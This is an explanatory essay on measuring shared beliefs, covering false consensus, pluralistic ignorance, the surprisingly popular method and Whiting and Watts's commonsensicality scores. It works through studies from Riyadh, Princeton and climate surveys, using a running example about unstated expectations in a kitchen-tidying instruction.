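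An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. This scoring rewards honesty because people expect their own view to be more common than predicted. With the uniform prior, someone who holds a view expects 67% of people to share it. But they also know that people who don't hold it will predict only 33%, so the average prediction should be about 2/3 × 67 + 1/3 × 33 = 56%. The opposite view should then be less common than predicted. The argument requires many respondents who start from the same prior and expect one another to be honest.

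MIT's page *Bayesian truth serum* says that people's predictions of others' answers reveal "meta-knowledge", or knowledge of what other people know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this in 2017 to find the correct answers to questions that most people get wrong. Their "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its average predicted share by the most. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is actually Harrisburg. The 65 who say yes predict that 85% will say yes. The 35 who say no know that the mistake is common, and predict that 75% will say yes. On average, the group predicts that 18.5% will say no, but 35% do, so the method chooses "no".

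| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference | Truth serum score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 65% | 81.5% | −16.5 points | −0.22 |
| No | 35% | 18.5% | +16.5 points | +0.67 |

The surprisingly popular answer is right even though the majority vote is wrong. The method depends on the minority knowing what the majority thinks, and would fail if those who knew about Harrisburg assumed that everyone else did too. It also can't settle matters of taste. If bare worktops turn out to be surprisingly popular, that is a case of pluralistic ignorance and doesn't make them correct.

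### How to test a dataset for too much weight on one's own view

A single survey question isn't enough to show that people rely too much on their own view. Suppose people say whether they agree with a statement and estimate how many others do. If nobody knows what other information they had, a 15-point gap between the average estimates of those who agree and those who disagree could be too large, too small or just right. Even a gap above 33 points proves little on a topic where people expect nearly everyone to give the same answer.

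The cleanest test needs an experiment. Show each participant the genuine answers of a few randomly selected people, say four, and ask about the rest of the group. Then fit the regression

estimate = *a* + *b* × own answer + *c* × number of the four who hold the view

where "own answer" is 1 for holders and 0 for everyone else. If people treat themselves as one more member of the group, *b* equals *c*. If *b* is clearly larger, they give their own view too much weight. With a uniform prior, both should be 1/7, or about 14 points, but comparing them with each other doesn't depend on getting the prior right. It is worth running a version in which participants have to look the answers up, since the Bonn students passed the test only when the screen did this for them.

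An existing survey can show whether people overestimate how common their own views are, provided it covers many questions and the true shares are known. Each person's error on a view is their estimate of the share who hold it minus the true share. Their excess is their average error on views they hold minus their average error on views they don't. A woman whose estimates average 5 points too high for the views she holds and 4 points too low for the others has an excess of 9 points. The survey shows a bias if the average excess across everyone is reliably above zero. The true shares must come from a representative sample of the group the question asks about, and the questions should range from nearly unanimous to evenly split. People tend to underestimate large shares and mostly hold popular views, which lowers the excess, so a positive result is better evidence for the bias than a zero is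 against it.

Two other things can produce an excess in such a survey. The camps may have understood a vague question differently, as in the experiments in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, so the wording should leave little to interpret. Or people may have described their friends accurately but assumed the whole country is like them. Researchers can check this by asking people what share of their friends hold each view and adding that share to a regression of the errors on people's own answers. If people's own answers then no longer predict the errors, the excess probably comes from generalizing from friends. Researchers should also calculate the excess separately for people who are often in the minority, because the overall average can be small even when the people with the most unusual expectations are far off.

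## How to detect agreement that people fail to see

To find out whether a group underestimates its own agreement, a researcher needs a trustworthy figure for what its members privately think. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether people on a street realise how many of their neighbours would mind a helper rearranging their cupboards. The researcher asks the residents anonymously whether they would mind, and also what percentage of the others would say yes, perhaps with a small prize for the best guess. If 80% would mind and the average guess is 50%, the residents underestimate their agreement by 30 percentage points.

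Counting the guesses below half is also useful. If 80% of residents share a view, one of them who guesses 60% is 20 points out but still knows that most people agree, while one who guesses 40% wrongly believes they are in the minority. The question about residents' own views and the question about others' views have to cover the same people and use the same wording, which isn't always the case in published studies.

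### How a norm survives when hardly anyone supports it

People see what others do, but they have to guess why. In an office of twenty people, everyone might stay until seven even though eighteen of them would rather leave at five. Each of the eighteen stays to avoid looking lazy but assumes that the others stay because they are dedicated. So every evening, each of them sees nineteen colleagues stay late and takes this as more evidence that people support the norm, although almost nobody does.

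*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically why nobody leaves first. In the model, each person feels social pressure when they disagree with others and discomfort when they depart from what they know to be true, and they change position only if this lowers one without raising the other. The first person to object to the late hours would feel less discomfort but more pressure, so nobody objects, and the group can go on agreeing on something that all its members know to be untrue. In models that add the two together, discomfort can outweigh pressure, so a sufficiently unhappy employee would eventually speak up.

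The model explains why people keep quiet, but not why they misread one another's silence. People can see through public agreement when something makes them suspicious. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025) told participants about a team of five who chose between two model aeroplanes by voting aloud in turn. Four privately preferred the blue design, and the fifth, who in some versions was very popular, preferred the yellow one. Participants realised that status and earlier votes could make people vote against their own beliefs, and they trusted a public consensus only as far as they thought it reflected what the speakers believed. But Richardson and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with coloured balls, in which people trusted a unanimous verdict just as much when the speakers had heard one another as when each had answered privately.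 People probably have little reason to be suspicious when everybody in an office is sitting at a desk.

### Drinking at Princeton and women's jobs in Riyadh

The classic field study, Prentice and Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), surveyed Princeton undergraduates. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds psychology experiments for simulated participants, describes the design. In one survey, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with campus drinking and how comfortable the average student was. In another, 242 students also rated their friends, and the survey varied whether they answered about themselves or others first. Students consistently rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. If the sample is representative, the average of the students' own ratings is the average student's rating, so accurate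 estimates of the average student should have matched it.

Prentice and Miller also looked at how much students thought their peers differed from one another. According to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), students' estimates of their peers' attitudes varied less than the students' own attitudes did. This could make a dissenter feel lonelier than misjudging the average attitude alone would. In a further survey of 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt that their views differed from other students' were less inclined to act on those views and more alienated.

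Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, took more care to keep answers private. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the 29 others. Every other chair faced the back of the room so that neighbours couldn't see each other's phones, and the men identified themselves only by the last three digits of their phone numbers. The survey included a statement that women should be allowed to work outside the home, placed among questions on unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. The men said whether they agreed and guessed how many of the others did. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

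Eighty-seven percent of the men agreed, and about three quarters underestimated that share. The errors were modest, though. Supporters guessed 6.7 percentage points too low on average and opponents 11 points too low, and this 4.3-point difference is a small false consensus effect. The average guess was about 80%, so most men probably knew that they were in the majority. In a national online sample of about 1,500 people, who had to guess about strangers, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the share.

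Lack of conversation explains the misperception better than a failure to notice a recent change in opinion. In one national survey, many Saudi men reported that they rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. These men made very large errors on average, while men who discussed it often made very small ones. A recent change is probably not the whole explanation, since 77% of Saudi men already supported women's work in a separate survey in 2010–2011.

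*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked students at King Saud University the same questions and found largely the same underestimation among both men and women, but markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. A man can think women should be *allowed* to work and still not want his wife to take a job, so the 87% shows agreement about a right, not about what people should do.

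### Climate surveys, where the error can go either way

In 2021 and 2022, the Global Climate Change Survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would. While 69% said they would, the average guess was 43%, so unlike the men in Riyadh, these respondents on average mistook a majority for a minority. The average guess was too low in every country, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

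The 11-country study by Geiger and colleagues produced more complicated results because it gave people more than two answers to choose from. Participants estimated how many of their compatriots thought that climate change was mainly human-caused, partly human-caused, not human-caused or not happening, and how many didn't know. In seven countries they underestimated the share who thought it mainly human-caused, by as much as 12.3 points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by as much as 17.3 points in China. The true shares were 55% in Brazil and 24% in China, so the average guesses were almost the same, at about 43% and 41%.

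Most Chinese respondents thought climate change was partly human-caused, and participants underestimated the size of that group by 29.1 points. When Geiger and colleagues combined the two human-caused answers, participants in all 11 countries underestimated the total. So a researcher could report that the Chinese either overestimate or underestimate their compatriots' belief in human-caused climate change, depending on which answers count as belief.

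### Tattooed teachers

Everyday norms of appearance get much less attention than politics. In *The Illusion of Disapproval*, Kormos, Lengyel and colleagues (2026) asked 1,226 people in Hungary whether a tattoo made them judge a teacher more positively or negatively, and how they thought teachers in general and parents would judge that teacher. Among serving teachers, the share who were positive themselves was 12 percentage points higher than the share who thought teachers in general would be. Among university and secondary-school students, the corresponding gaps were between 62 and 70 points.

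Most of that contrast has other explanations. Only the teachers' questionnaire had a neutral option, and 63.5% of teachers chose it for their own view. Of the teachers who took a side, 57% were positive themselves, but of those who took a side about their colleagues, only 10% thought their colleagues were positive. The students were comparing their own views with those of teachers, a group they don't belong to. They were right that teachers were less keen than students, but they exaggerated the difference.

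The 57% and 10% also differ in kind from the climate figures, because teachers ticked a box for their colleagues' reaction instead of estimating a percentage. If every teacher had thought that 45% of their colleagues were positive, perhaps nobody would have ticked "positive", and a 12-point error would have looked like a 57-point one. The result suggests that teachers exaggerate each other's disapproval, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. Kormos and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of peers' attitudes. They also recruited the teachers, most of whom taught physical education, through personal networks.

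Respondents who knew tattooed teachers were somewhat more accepting themselves, but after Kormos and colleagues accounted for other differences, these respondents were no less likely to think that others disapproved. This makes sense, since people can't learn what the rest of the staff thinks just by meeting a tattooed colleague.

### When private answers are flattering

All these studies assume that people answer truthfully about themselves. If people claim to be more generous or tolerant than they are, their guesses about others may be accurate and still look too pessimistic. Bursztyn and Yang concede that where stigma is strong, people's answers about others may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves, and they cite work on social distancing during the pandemic where this mattered. The Princeton students may also have wanted to look sensible to a researcher.

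One remedy is to make a person's answer impossible to identify. In a "list experiment", half the participants see a list of, say, four contentious opinions and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with the sensitive opinion added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.8, about 80% of people hold the sensitive opinion, though none of them had to say so directly. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in their national survey and found 80% support for women working, compared with 82% when they asked directly. To check whether men expected others to answer dishonestly, they also asked them to guess others' answers and, separately, others' true opinions. The guesses were nearly the same. Flattering answers therefore probably explain very little of the Saudi gap.

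Survey answers that don't match behavior are a bigger worry when people promise money. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on experiments by Tiede, Maur and Betsch in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when given the chance. Participants slightly underestimated how many would say yes, guessing 34%, but greatly overestimated how many would donate, guessing 23%.

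This doesn't prove that the other 33% were lying. Tiede told Milligan that more people might have given if they had had more time and a free choice of charity. Such answers also have some connection to behavior, since Americans who told the Global Climate Change Survey's researchers that they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. According to the climate news outlet Drilled, researchers also tell respondents that their answers will go to the government, or hide the climate questions among others. But people who donate more than others may still donate much less than they promised. The 26-point global gap would disappear entirely if true willingness were 43% instead of 69%, which is plausible if the WWF results are representative. Believing that climate change is human-caused doesn't require giving any money, so the gaps that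 Geiger and colleagues found are less vulnerable to this problem.

### When uncertain guesses drift towards the middle

People who aren't sure of a percentage tend to guess closer to 50%. If they report a figure halfway between the truth and 50%, a true 90% becomes 70%, and a true 20% becomes 35%. Their answers are then too low for popular views and too high for unpopular ones, even if nobody hides their own views or misreads anyone else's.

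The drift can be perfectly reasonable. Under the urn formula, a person who has seen *k* supporters among *n* randomly chosen people should estimate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the true share is *p*, the average estimate is

(*np* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = [*n*/(*n* + 2)] × *p* + [2/(*n* + 2)] × 50%

With *n* = 2, both weights are a half, so people who reason well but know the views of only two others will, on average, give an estimate halfway between the truth and 50%. With *n* = 18, their average estimate is only a tenth of the way from the truth to 50%, so they estimate a true 90% as 86%. The small errors of Saudi men who often discussed women's work therefore have two possible explanations. Conversation may have exposed false appearances, or it may have given the men a larger sample.

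The table shows how much error would remain in several of the climate results if everyone drifted halfway, an assumption used only for illustration.

| What people estimated | True share | Average guess | Error | Halfway to 50% | Error left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would give 1% of income (125 countries) | 69% | 43% | −26 | 59.5% | −16.5 |
| Partly or mainly human-caused (Brazil) | 88% | 67% | −21 | 69% | −2 |
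| Mainly human-caused (Brazil) | 55% | 43% | −12 | 52.5% | −9.5 |
| Mainly human-caused (China) | 24% | 41% | +17 | 37% | +4 |
| Said they would donate to WWF | 37% | 34% | −3 | 43.5% | −9.5 |
| Did donate to WWF | 4% | 23% | +19 | 27% | −4 |

Correcting for drift towards 50% removes almost all of Brazil's 21-point error and most of China's overestimate. It also removes the Saudi result in Riyadh, since a drift of one fifth of the way to 50% is enough to turn 87% into 80%. But drift towards 50% can't move a guess from above 50% to below it, so at least 7 of the 26 points in the global survey must have another cause. Drift can't fully explain Americans' beliefs about climate policy either. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that the 6,119 people surveyed underestimated that support by nearly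 half. At that rate, people would guess that a policy with 75% support had about 40%.

But guesses may drift towards a point other than 50%. Somebody who knew nothing and had to divide 100% among the five climate answers might give each 20%. The two WWF guesses fit a rule in which guesses drift two thirds of the way from the surveyed figure towards about 33%. The same rule turns the global survey's 69% into 45%, close to the actual guess of 43%. Such a rule can fit any two numbers, and the third comes from other countries and a different question, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, most of the global gap arises because people know little about each other and start by assuming that about a third of people would make a sacrifice. They would still be wrong about their compatriots, even if nobody hid their views.

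Bursztyn and Yang's review contains evidence against drift towards 50% as a general explanation. If guesses drifted that way, people should be most accurate about evenly divided questions, but the review found no sign of this. Paying people for accuracy also made no systematic difference. For almost half of the beliefs, at least two and a half times as many people erred on one side of the truth as on the other, and this imbalance was largely unrelated to the true value. However, the review compares questions on very different subjects. It also counts a guess as correct if it lies within half a standard deviation of the truth, which is a wide margin on some topics.

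The newer experiments allow a closer comparison because the same people estimated both common and rare things within one subject. Participants underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated it for unpopular ones, and they made the same errors about common and uncommon behaviours. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the work by Tiede and colleagues covering 5,081 participants, argues that rational, general processes of estimating proportions can account for errors in both directions. Drift toward the middle probably explains a large part of the climate gaps where the average guess stays above 50%, and less of those where it falls below 50%.

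A study can guard against estimates drifting towards 50% by including views that are rare, evenly split and nearly unanimous. If people underestimate support for a policy that half the population favours, drift can't be the reason. Researchers can also ask how sure people are, since those who are certain have little reason to hedge. Another option is to check whether people rank views correctly by popularity. Drift might turn true shares of 80%, 70% and 40% into 65%, 60% and 45%, but the order stays the same, so people who get the order wrong are making some other mistake. *Misperceptions of Support for Climate Policy Represent Multiple Phenomena* (Lees, Colaizzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes misjudging support for a single policy from misjudging which policies have more support, and reports that different factors predict the two errors.

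### What changes when people learn the truth

In the Riyadh experiment, half the men saw a chart of how the men in their own session had answered. All the participants then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The service was the choice of 23% of the men who had not seen the chart and 32% of those who had. The increase came only from men who had underestimated support.

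Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. In the control group, 6% of wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had been to an interview. Among wives of men who had seen the chart, 16% had applied and 6% had been to an interview. The sample was too small to show whether more of them got jobs, and the researchers relied on husbands to report what their wives had done. A separate experiment studied women directly, using about 300 whom a survey company was recruiting. The company told some of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, then offered all of them a choice between telephoning from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. The information raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to 33%, and company records show that more of the women who received it turned up for the mall work.

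Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested whether correcting students' beliefs about their peers would reduce drinking. They had some new students discuss how they misjudged each other's attitudes to alcohol, while others discussed how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

Climate corrections have been much less successful. Geiger and colleagues told people who believed in human-caused climate change how many of their compatriots agreed. This made them very slightly more willing to voice their opinion (0.05 standard deviations), but no more willing to change their lifestyle or support government action. The message did raise estimates of agreement, at least in Brazil, where the increase was 10.8 points in a follow-up with 219 people. In a study by Tiede and colleagues, participants who heard that 68% of people were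 willing to donate said they were more willing themselves, but the message had no obvious effect on donations.

A likely reason for the difference is that a correction helps when fear of disapproval held people back. In Saudi Arabia, a wife's job outside the home is visible to the neighbours, and her husband may worry about what they think. A WWF donation is private, and learning that others approve of it doesn't make it any cheaper. In a statement from the University of Erfurt, Tiede's team recommends removing practical hurdles instead. Bursztyn and Yang found that large changes in behaviour mostly appear in studies that measure behaviour immediately after the correction, so the Saudi job applications months later are an exception.

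Survey correlations can make correcting people's estimates of others look more promising than it is. In the Global Climate Change Survey, each extra percentage point in a person's estimate of others' willingness to contribute was associated with a 0.46-percentage-point higher probability of being willing to contribute themselves. This correlation would appear if people contributed because they expected others to, in which case raising their estimates should increase contributions. But it would also appear if willing people assumed that others were like them (the false consensus effect), in which case raising their estimates would have no effect on contributions.

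## How to measure how much common sense is shared

Studies of false consensus and pluralistic ignorance usually test a few opinions at a time, often ones that people argue about. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured both agreement and people's awareness of it across thousands of claims, most of them much more ordinary.

Researchers collected 4,407 claims, such as "A ball is round" and "Pausing before proceeding can lead to better results", and recruited 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. This produced 102,300 ratings, or about 23 per claim. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen,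 Watts and Whiting, 2026) describes these data in detail and uses them to score language models on the same claims.

### Scoring a claim and scoring a person

A claim's consensus score says how far opinion is from an even split. If a share *d* of the raters agree with the claim, then

consensus = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|

A claim's consensus score is 0 when half the raters agree with it and 1 when they all agree or all disagree, so a claim that everybody rejects scores as high as one that everybody accepts. The awareness score is the share of raters who correctly say which side the majority is on. Whiting and Watts combine the two into a score they call commonsensicality, the geometric mean √(consensus × awareness).

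For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of them thought most people would. Consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5) = 0.73 and awareness is 0.95, so the claim scores 0.83, the geometric mean of the two. With a geometric mean, a high score on one part can't make up for a very low score on the other. If opinion were evenly split and everyone was aware of the result, an ordinary average would give the claim 0.5, while the geometric mean would give it zero.

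Each person also gets a score, which is the geometric mean of their consensus and their awareness. Consensus is the share of claims they rated on which they sided with the majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predicted the majority's answer. Someone who sides with the majority on 40 of 50 claims and correctly predicts its answer on 45 scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%.

The median person scored 79% and the median claim 70%, but the two scores use different scales. A claim's consensus score is zero when raters split evenly, whereas a person who answered at random would still side with the majority about half the time. If 79% of raters are on the majority side of a claim and 79% predict the majority correctly, the claim scores √(0.58 × 0.79), or 68%, so the two medians describe roughly the same amount of agreement. About one person in five disagrees with the majority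 on a typical claim that someone had presented as obvious.

### What a whole group shares

A population could agree widely on each claim and still contain few people who agree on all of them. Whiting and Watts therefore also measured collective common sense, which they call *pq* common sense: the fraction *p* of people who give the same answers on at least a fraction *q* of the claims. Answers count as the same only if people match in both their own view of the claim and their prediction about others.

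The table shows what an invented group of five people think a helper should do when tidying a kitchen. Each cell gives a person's own view, then whether they think most of the group would agree.

| Person | Wash the dirty plates | Wipe the worktop | Leave the cupboards as they are | Put the toaster away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| B | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
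| C | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no | no, no |
| D | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| E | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no | no, no |
| Consensus | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Awareness | 100% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Commonsensicality | 100% | 69% | 49% | 40% |

Four of the five want their cupboards left alone, but only two realise that most of the group wants this. This is pluralistic ignorance, and it lowers the claim's score by lowering awareness. The toaster rule scores low because opinion is nearly evenly split, even though everyone except A knows that most of the group rejects it.

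All five people share one claim, so *p* is 100% when *q* is 25%. Four people share two claims, the ones about the plates and the worktop, so *p* is 80% when *q* is 50%. At most two people share any three claims, so *p* drops to 40% when *q* is 75%. No two people share all four, so when *q* is 100%, *p* is 20%, which represents a single person.

To do this with the real data, Whiting and Watts needed every rater's answers on every claim, about nine million ratings, but had roughly 1% of them. They trained a statistical model to predict the rest from what they knew about the raters and the claims, according to *Commonsensicality* by CSSLab, Watts's research group at the University of Pennsylvania. They then searched for the largest groups of people with matching answers.

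*Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of seminar slides about the paper (Liu, 2024), gives the results for 50 claims chosen from across the range of scores. The largest group that shared a quarter of the claims contained only about 8% of people, and almost nobody shared half of them. Even these figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

Whiting concluded, in an article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, that each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own. However, *p* has to fall quickly as more claims are included, even when people agree a lot on each one. Suppose 82% of people give the same pair of answers to each claim, and their answers to different claims are unrelated. Then only about 8% would match on all of 12 or 13 claims, a quarter of the 50. The low collective figure is therefore compatible with about four in five people agreeing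 on a typical claim.

The same multiplication applies to the unstated requirements in an instruction. If a request has ten, and 95% of people hold each one independently, only about 60% hold all ten. The true figure would be higher, because people who hold one requirement are probably more likely to hold the others. Still, even when nearly everyone shares each expectation, the person giving the instruction can easily be wrong to assume that nearly everyone shares all of them.

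### Facts about sand and rules about people

Plain statements of fact about the physical world scored highest. Online participants sorted all the claims by type, and Nguyen and colleagues found that facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Claims about physical reality also scored higher than claims about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Liu reports that claims about technology, natural science and geography scored high, while claims about philosophy, social science and religion scored low.

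Rules of conduct are usually opinions about social life, so they mostly belong to the lower-scoring types. But the averages differ by only 9 points, so particular rules could still score near the top. The social claims are also an odd collection. Almost a third of the corpus is aphorisms and sentences from American campaign emails, such as "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change". Disagreement about a sentence like that is very little evidence of whether people agree on what state to leave a kitchen in.

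Claims that people gave when asked directly for examples of common sense also scored higher than claims from the news, campaign emails and books of aphorisms. Liu takes this to mean that what people call common sense when asked differs from what they call common sense to win an argument. If that applies at home, "it's just common sense to clear the worktop" is weaker evidence that the belief is shared when the man says it during a disagreement about the toaster.

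Age, gender, education, income and political leaning made little difference to people's scores. Scores depended more on social perceptiveness, which Whiting and Watts tested by having people identify emotions from photographs of eyes, and on the ability to resist an obvious but wrong answer to a puzzle.

The finding about demographics means only that older and younger people, for example, sided with the overall majority about equally often. They could do so even if they disagreed with it about different things. If older people typically reject the majority view on ten of fifty claims and younger people reject it on a different ten, both groups score 80% for consensus but differ from each other on twenty claims.

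### Why a yes/no prediction can't reveal false consensus

Awareness measures whether people know which side the majority is on, but not how large they think the majority is. Of the people who rated the claim "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed with it and 100% said that most others would. Every rater was right about the majority, including the few who disagreed with the claim themselves. The 11-point gap doesn't show that they overestimated agreement, because a rater who expected 55% of people to agree and one who expected 99% would both have answered yes.

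A chart in CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* can lead readers to the same mistake. For each topic, it plots the percentage of raters who agree with the statements against the percentage who think others agree. The accompanying text describes technical topics as almost perfectly calibrated and says that people overestimate others' beliefs about religion. But equal percentages on a yes/no question are a sign of error. If 70% of people agree with a claim and everyone knows that most people do, 100% will say that most people agree. If only 70% say that, the other 30% are wrong. The overestimate for religion could be real if most raters rejected those statements, because anyone who said that most people accept them would be mistaken.

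To measure the false consensus effect, researchers would have to ask for a percentage, as Ross and colleagues did, with a question like "What percentage of adults in the United States would agree with this claim?" Whiting and Watts's data allow a cruder comparison of how often each camp said that most people would agree. For the accountant claim, this comparison would show no difference, even if the camps' percentage estimates were 30 points apart.

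The percentage question would also detect milder pluralistic ignorance, like that of the men in Riyadh, who guessed 80% on average when the true figure was 87%. Anyone who guessed 80% would have counted as fully aware on Whiting and Watts's question.

More raters would also be needed. If 11% of people disagree with a claim, 23 raters will include two or three of them, which is far too few for a reliable average. Finding 25 who disagree would take about 230 raters.

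### How much 23 American raters can establish

Even agreement can be measured only roughly with 23 raters. If a claim divides the population exactly in half, the majority among the raters will still average 58% by chance, so the claim will get an average consensus score of about 17% instead of zero. If 60% of the population agrees with a claim, most raters will disagree with it in about one sample in six. The researchers would then mark wrong everyone who correctly predicted the population's view.

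Scores at the top of the scale are also uncertain. When 5% of the population reject a claim, 23 randomly chosen raters will still accept it unanimously nearly a third of the time. Anyone using the scores to decide what can go unsaid therefore can't tell from 23 raters whether everybody accepts a claim or one person in twenty rejects it.

Nguyen and colleagues checked how stable the scores are by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and scoring every claim in each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, which they regard as evidence of how much people's common sense varies. But the correlation is low at least partly because each half had only about twelve ratings per claim. With a thousand ratings per claim, the two halves would give almost identical scores, however much people disagreed. A standard correction puts the reliability of the scores from all 23 ratings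 at about 0.75, which is good enough for comparing large groups of claims but poor for judging a single one.

All but ten of the 2,141 people originally recruited as raters in September 2022 were from the United States. In the final sample, 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and there were nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Whiting and Watts also didn't say who "most other people" were. Raters might have thought of Americans, everyone in the world or their friends, but their predictions were scored against the other raters' answers. A rater who correctly judged what most Americans think of the claim "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats" could lose a point because the sample leaned Democratic.

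The claims themselves are another limitation. Each began as something a person thought obvious, or at least plausible enough to persuade others, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably doesn't represent all of common sense. It likely lacks things that nobody would think of saying, such as that a helper shouldn't throw the clean plates away, and these may be what people agree on most. Some of the disagreement may also come from wording. One claim, from a database built for AI research, reads "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed." Others are ambiguous, like "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 raters accepted. Two raters may answer differently without disagreeing about anything if one takes the percentage literally and the other reads the claim as advice to show up.

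### Everyday norms in other countries

Whiting and Watts called a global study a logical next step, and Cao and Kim (2024), at the University of Pennsylvania, were adapting the method for more languages. CSSLab has also opened the survey to the public. Gardiner, who writes for the lab, reported over 100,000 visitors in one week after press coverage. That could solve the shortage of ratings, but people who visit a website to test their common sense are not a random sample of any country.

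The large cross-national studies of 2025 and 2026 use different methods but provide more evidence about conduct. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that could harm or bother others in a particular situation.

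According to Eriksson and colleagues, earlier research shows that people within one society generally agree about what is appropriate in a specific situation. This suggests that Whiting and Watts's social claims may have scored low partly because they are so general. For example, people can't sensibly say whether it is all right to laugh without knowing the situation, such as a party or a funeral.

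The participants in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) were mostly students, which could make each society look more uniform than it is. In the 54 societies with enough students for a separate analysis, the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, with a typical correlation of 0.98. But the two sets of averages were bound to be similar, because students made up most of the full samples.

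A country can also be too large a reference group. *Common to Whom?* (2026) put 515 questions about everyday customs to people in five regions of India. People within every region largely agreed with each other on 132 of the questions, but all five regions gave the same answer on only 52 (39% of the 132 and 10% of the 515). Agreement across all five regions was most common for traffic and transport, at 22.6% of questions, compared with 6.0% for food and 1.8% for festivals. National rules probably explain why traffic came first. Cooking has no equivalent rules, so a helper from another region could follow ordinary customs and still get the food wrong.

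These surveys show where people differ, but not whether they know what their neighbours think. *Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer by asking people to choose between following a cultural expectation and a personal preference. Answers were often split, most of all when the scenario was set in the respondent's own country. Respondents often recognised the local expectation but were more willing to go against it than against expectations in scenarios set abroad. In Whiting and Watts's terms, such a norm has high awareness and low consensus. A helper who asked these people what is customary would get fairly consistent answers, but those answers would often not match what they wanted for themselves.

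## Why people leave preferences out of their instructions

The man in the kitchen may have kept quiet about the toaster because he thinks everyone puts theirs away. For false consensus to explain his silence, four things have to be true:

1. He prefers a bare worktop.
2. He thinks nearly everyone else does too.
3. He therefore expects his friend to clear it unprompted.
4. He leaves the toaster out of his instruction because he expects this.

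Good evidence supports a weaker version of the second step, in which people who hold a preference think it is more common than other people do, but seldom close to universal. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate how well others understand them, which makes the third step plausible. The last step is much less clear, because people do leave out *facts* that they think the listener knows, but they may not treat preferences the same way. No published experiment seems to have asked people how common a preference is and then checked whether those same people leave it out of an instruction.

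### Speakers who think they have made themselves clear

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, tappers chose from a list of 25 songs, and listeners identified only 3 of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. The tappers had expected them to identify about half. A tapper hears the tune in their head and finds it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. But a friend who reads "tidy the kitchen" gets far more information than Newton's listeners did, so the size of the gap she found is a poor guide to ordinary instructions.

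*The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) studied people's tendency to overestimate how plainly their thoughts and feelings show. In one experiment, an audience tried to identify which of five people was lying. According to the blog You Are Not So Smart (2010), half of the liars thought the audience had caught them, but it had caught only a quarter, little better than random guessing. In another experiment, students tried to keep a straight face while tasting 15 cups of red liquid, some of them unpleasant. They expected about half of the observers to spot the bad drinks, but only about a third did. Gilovich and colleagues' explanation is that people start from how strongly they feel something themselves and don't adjust enough for the fact that others can't feel it.

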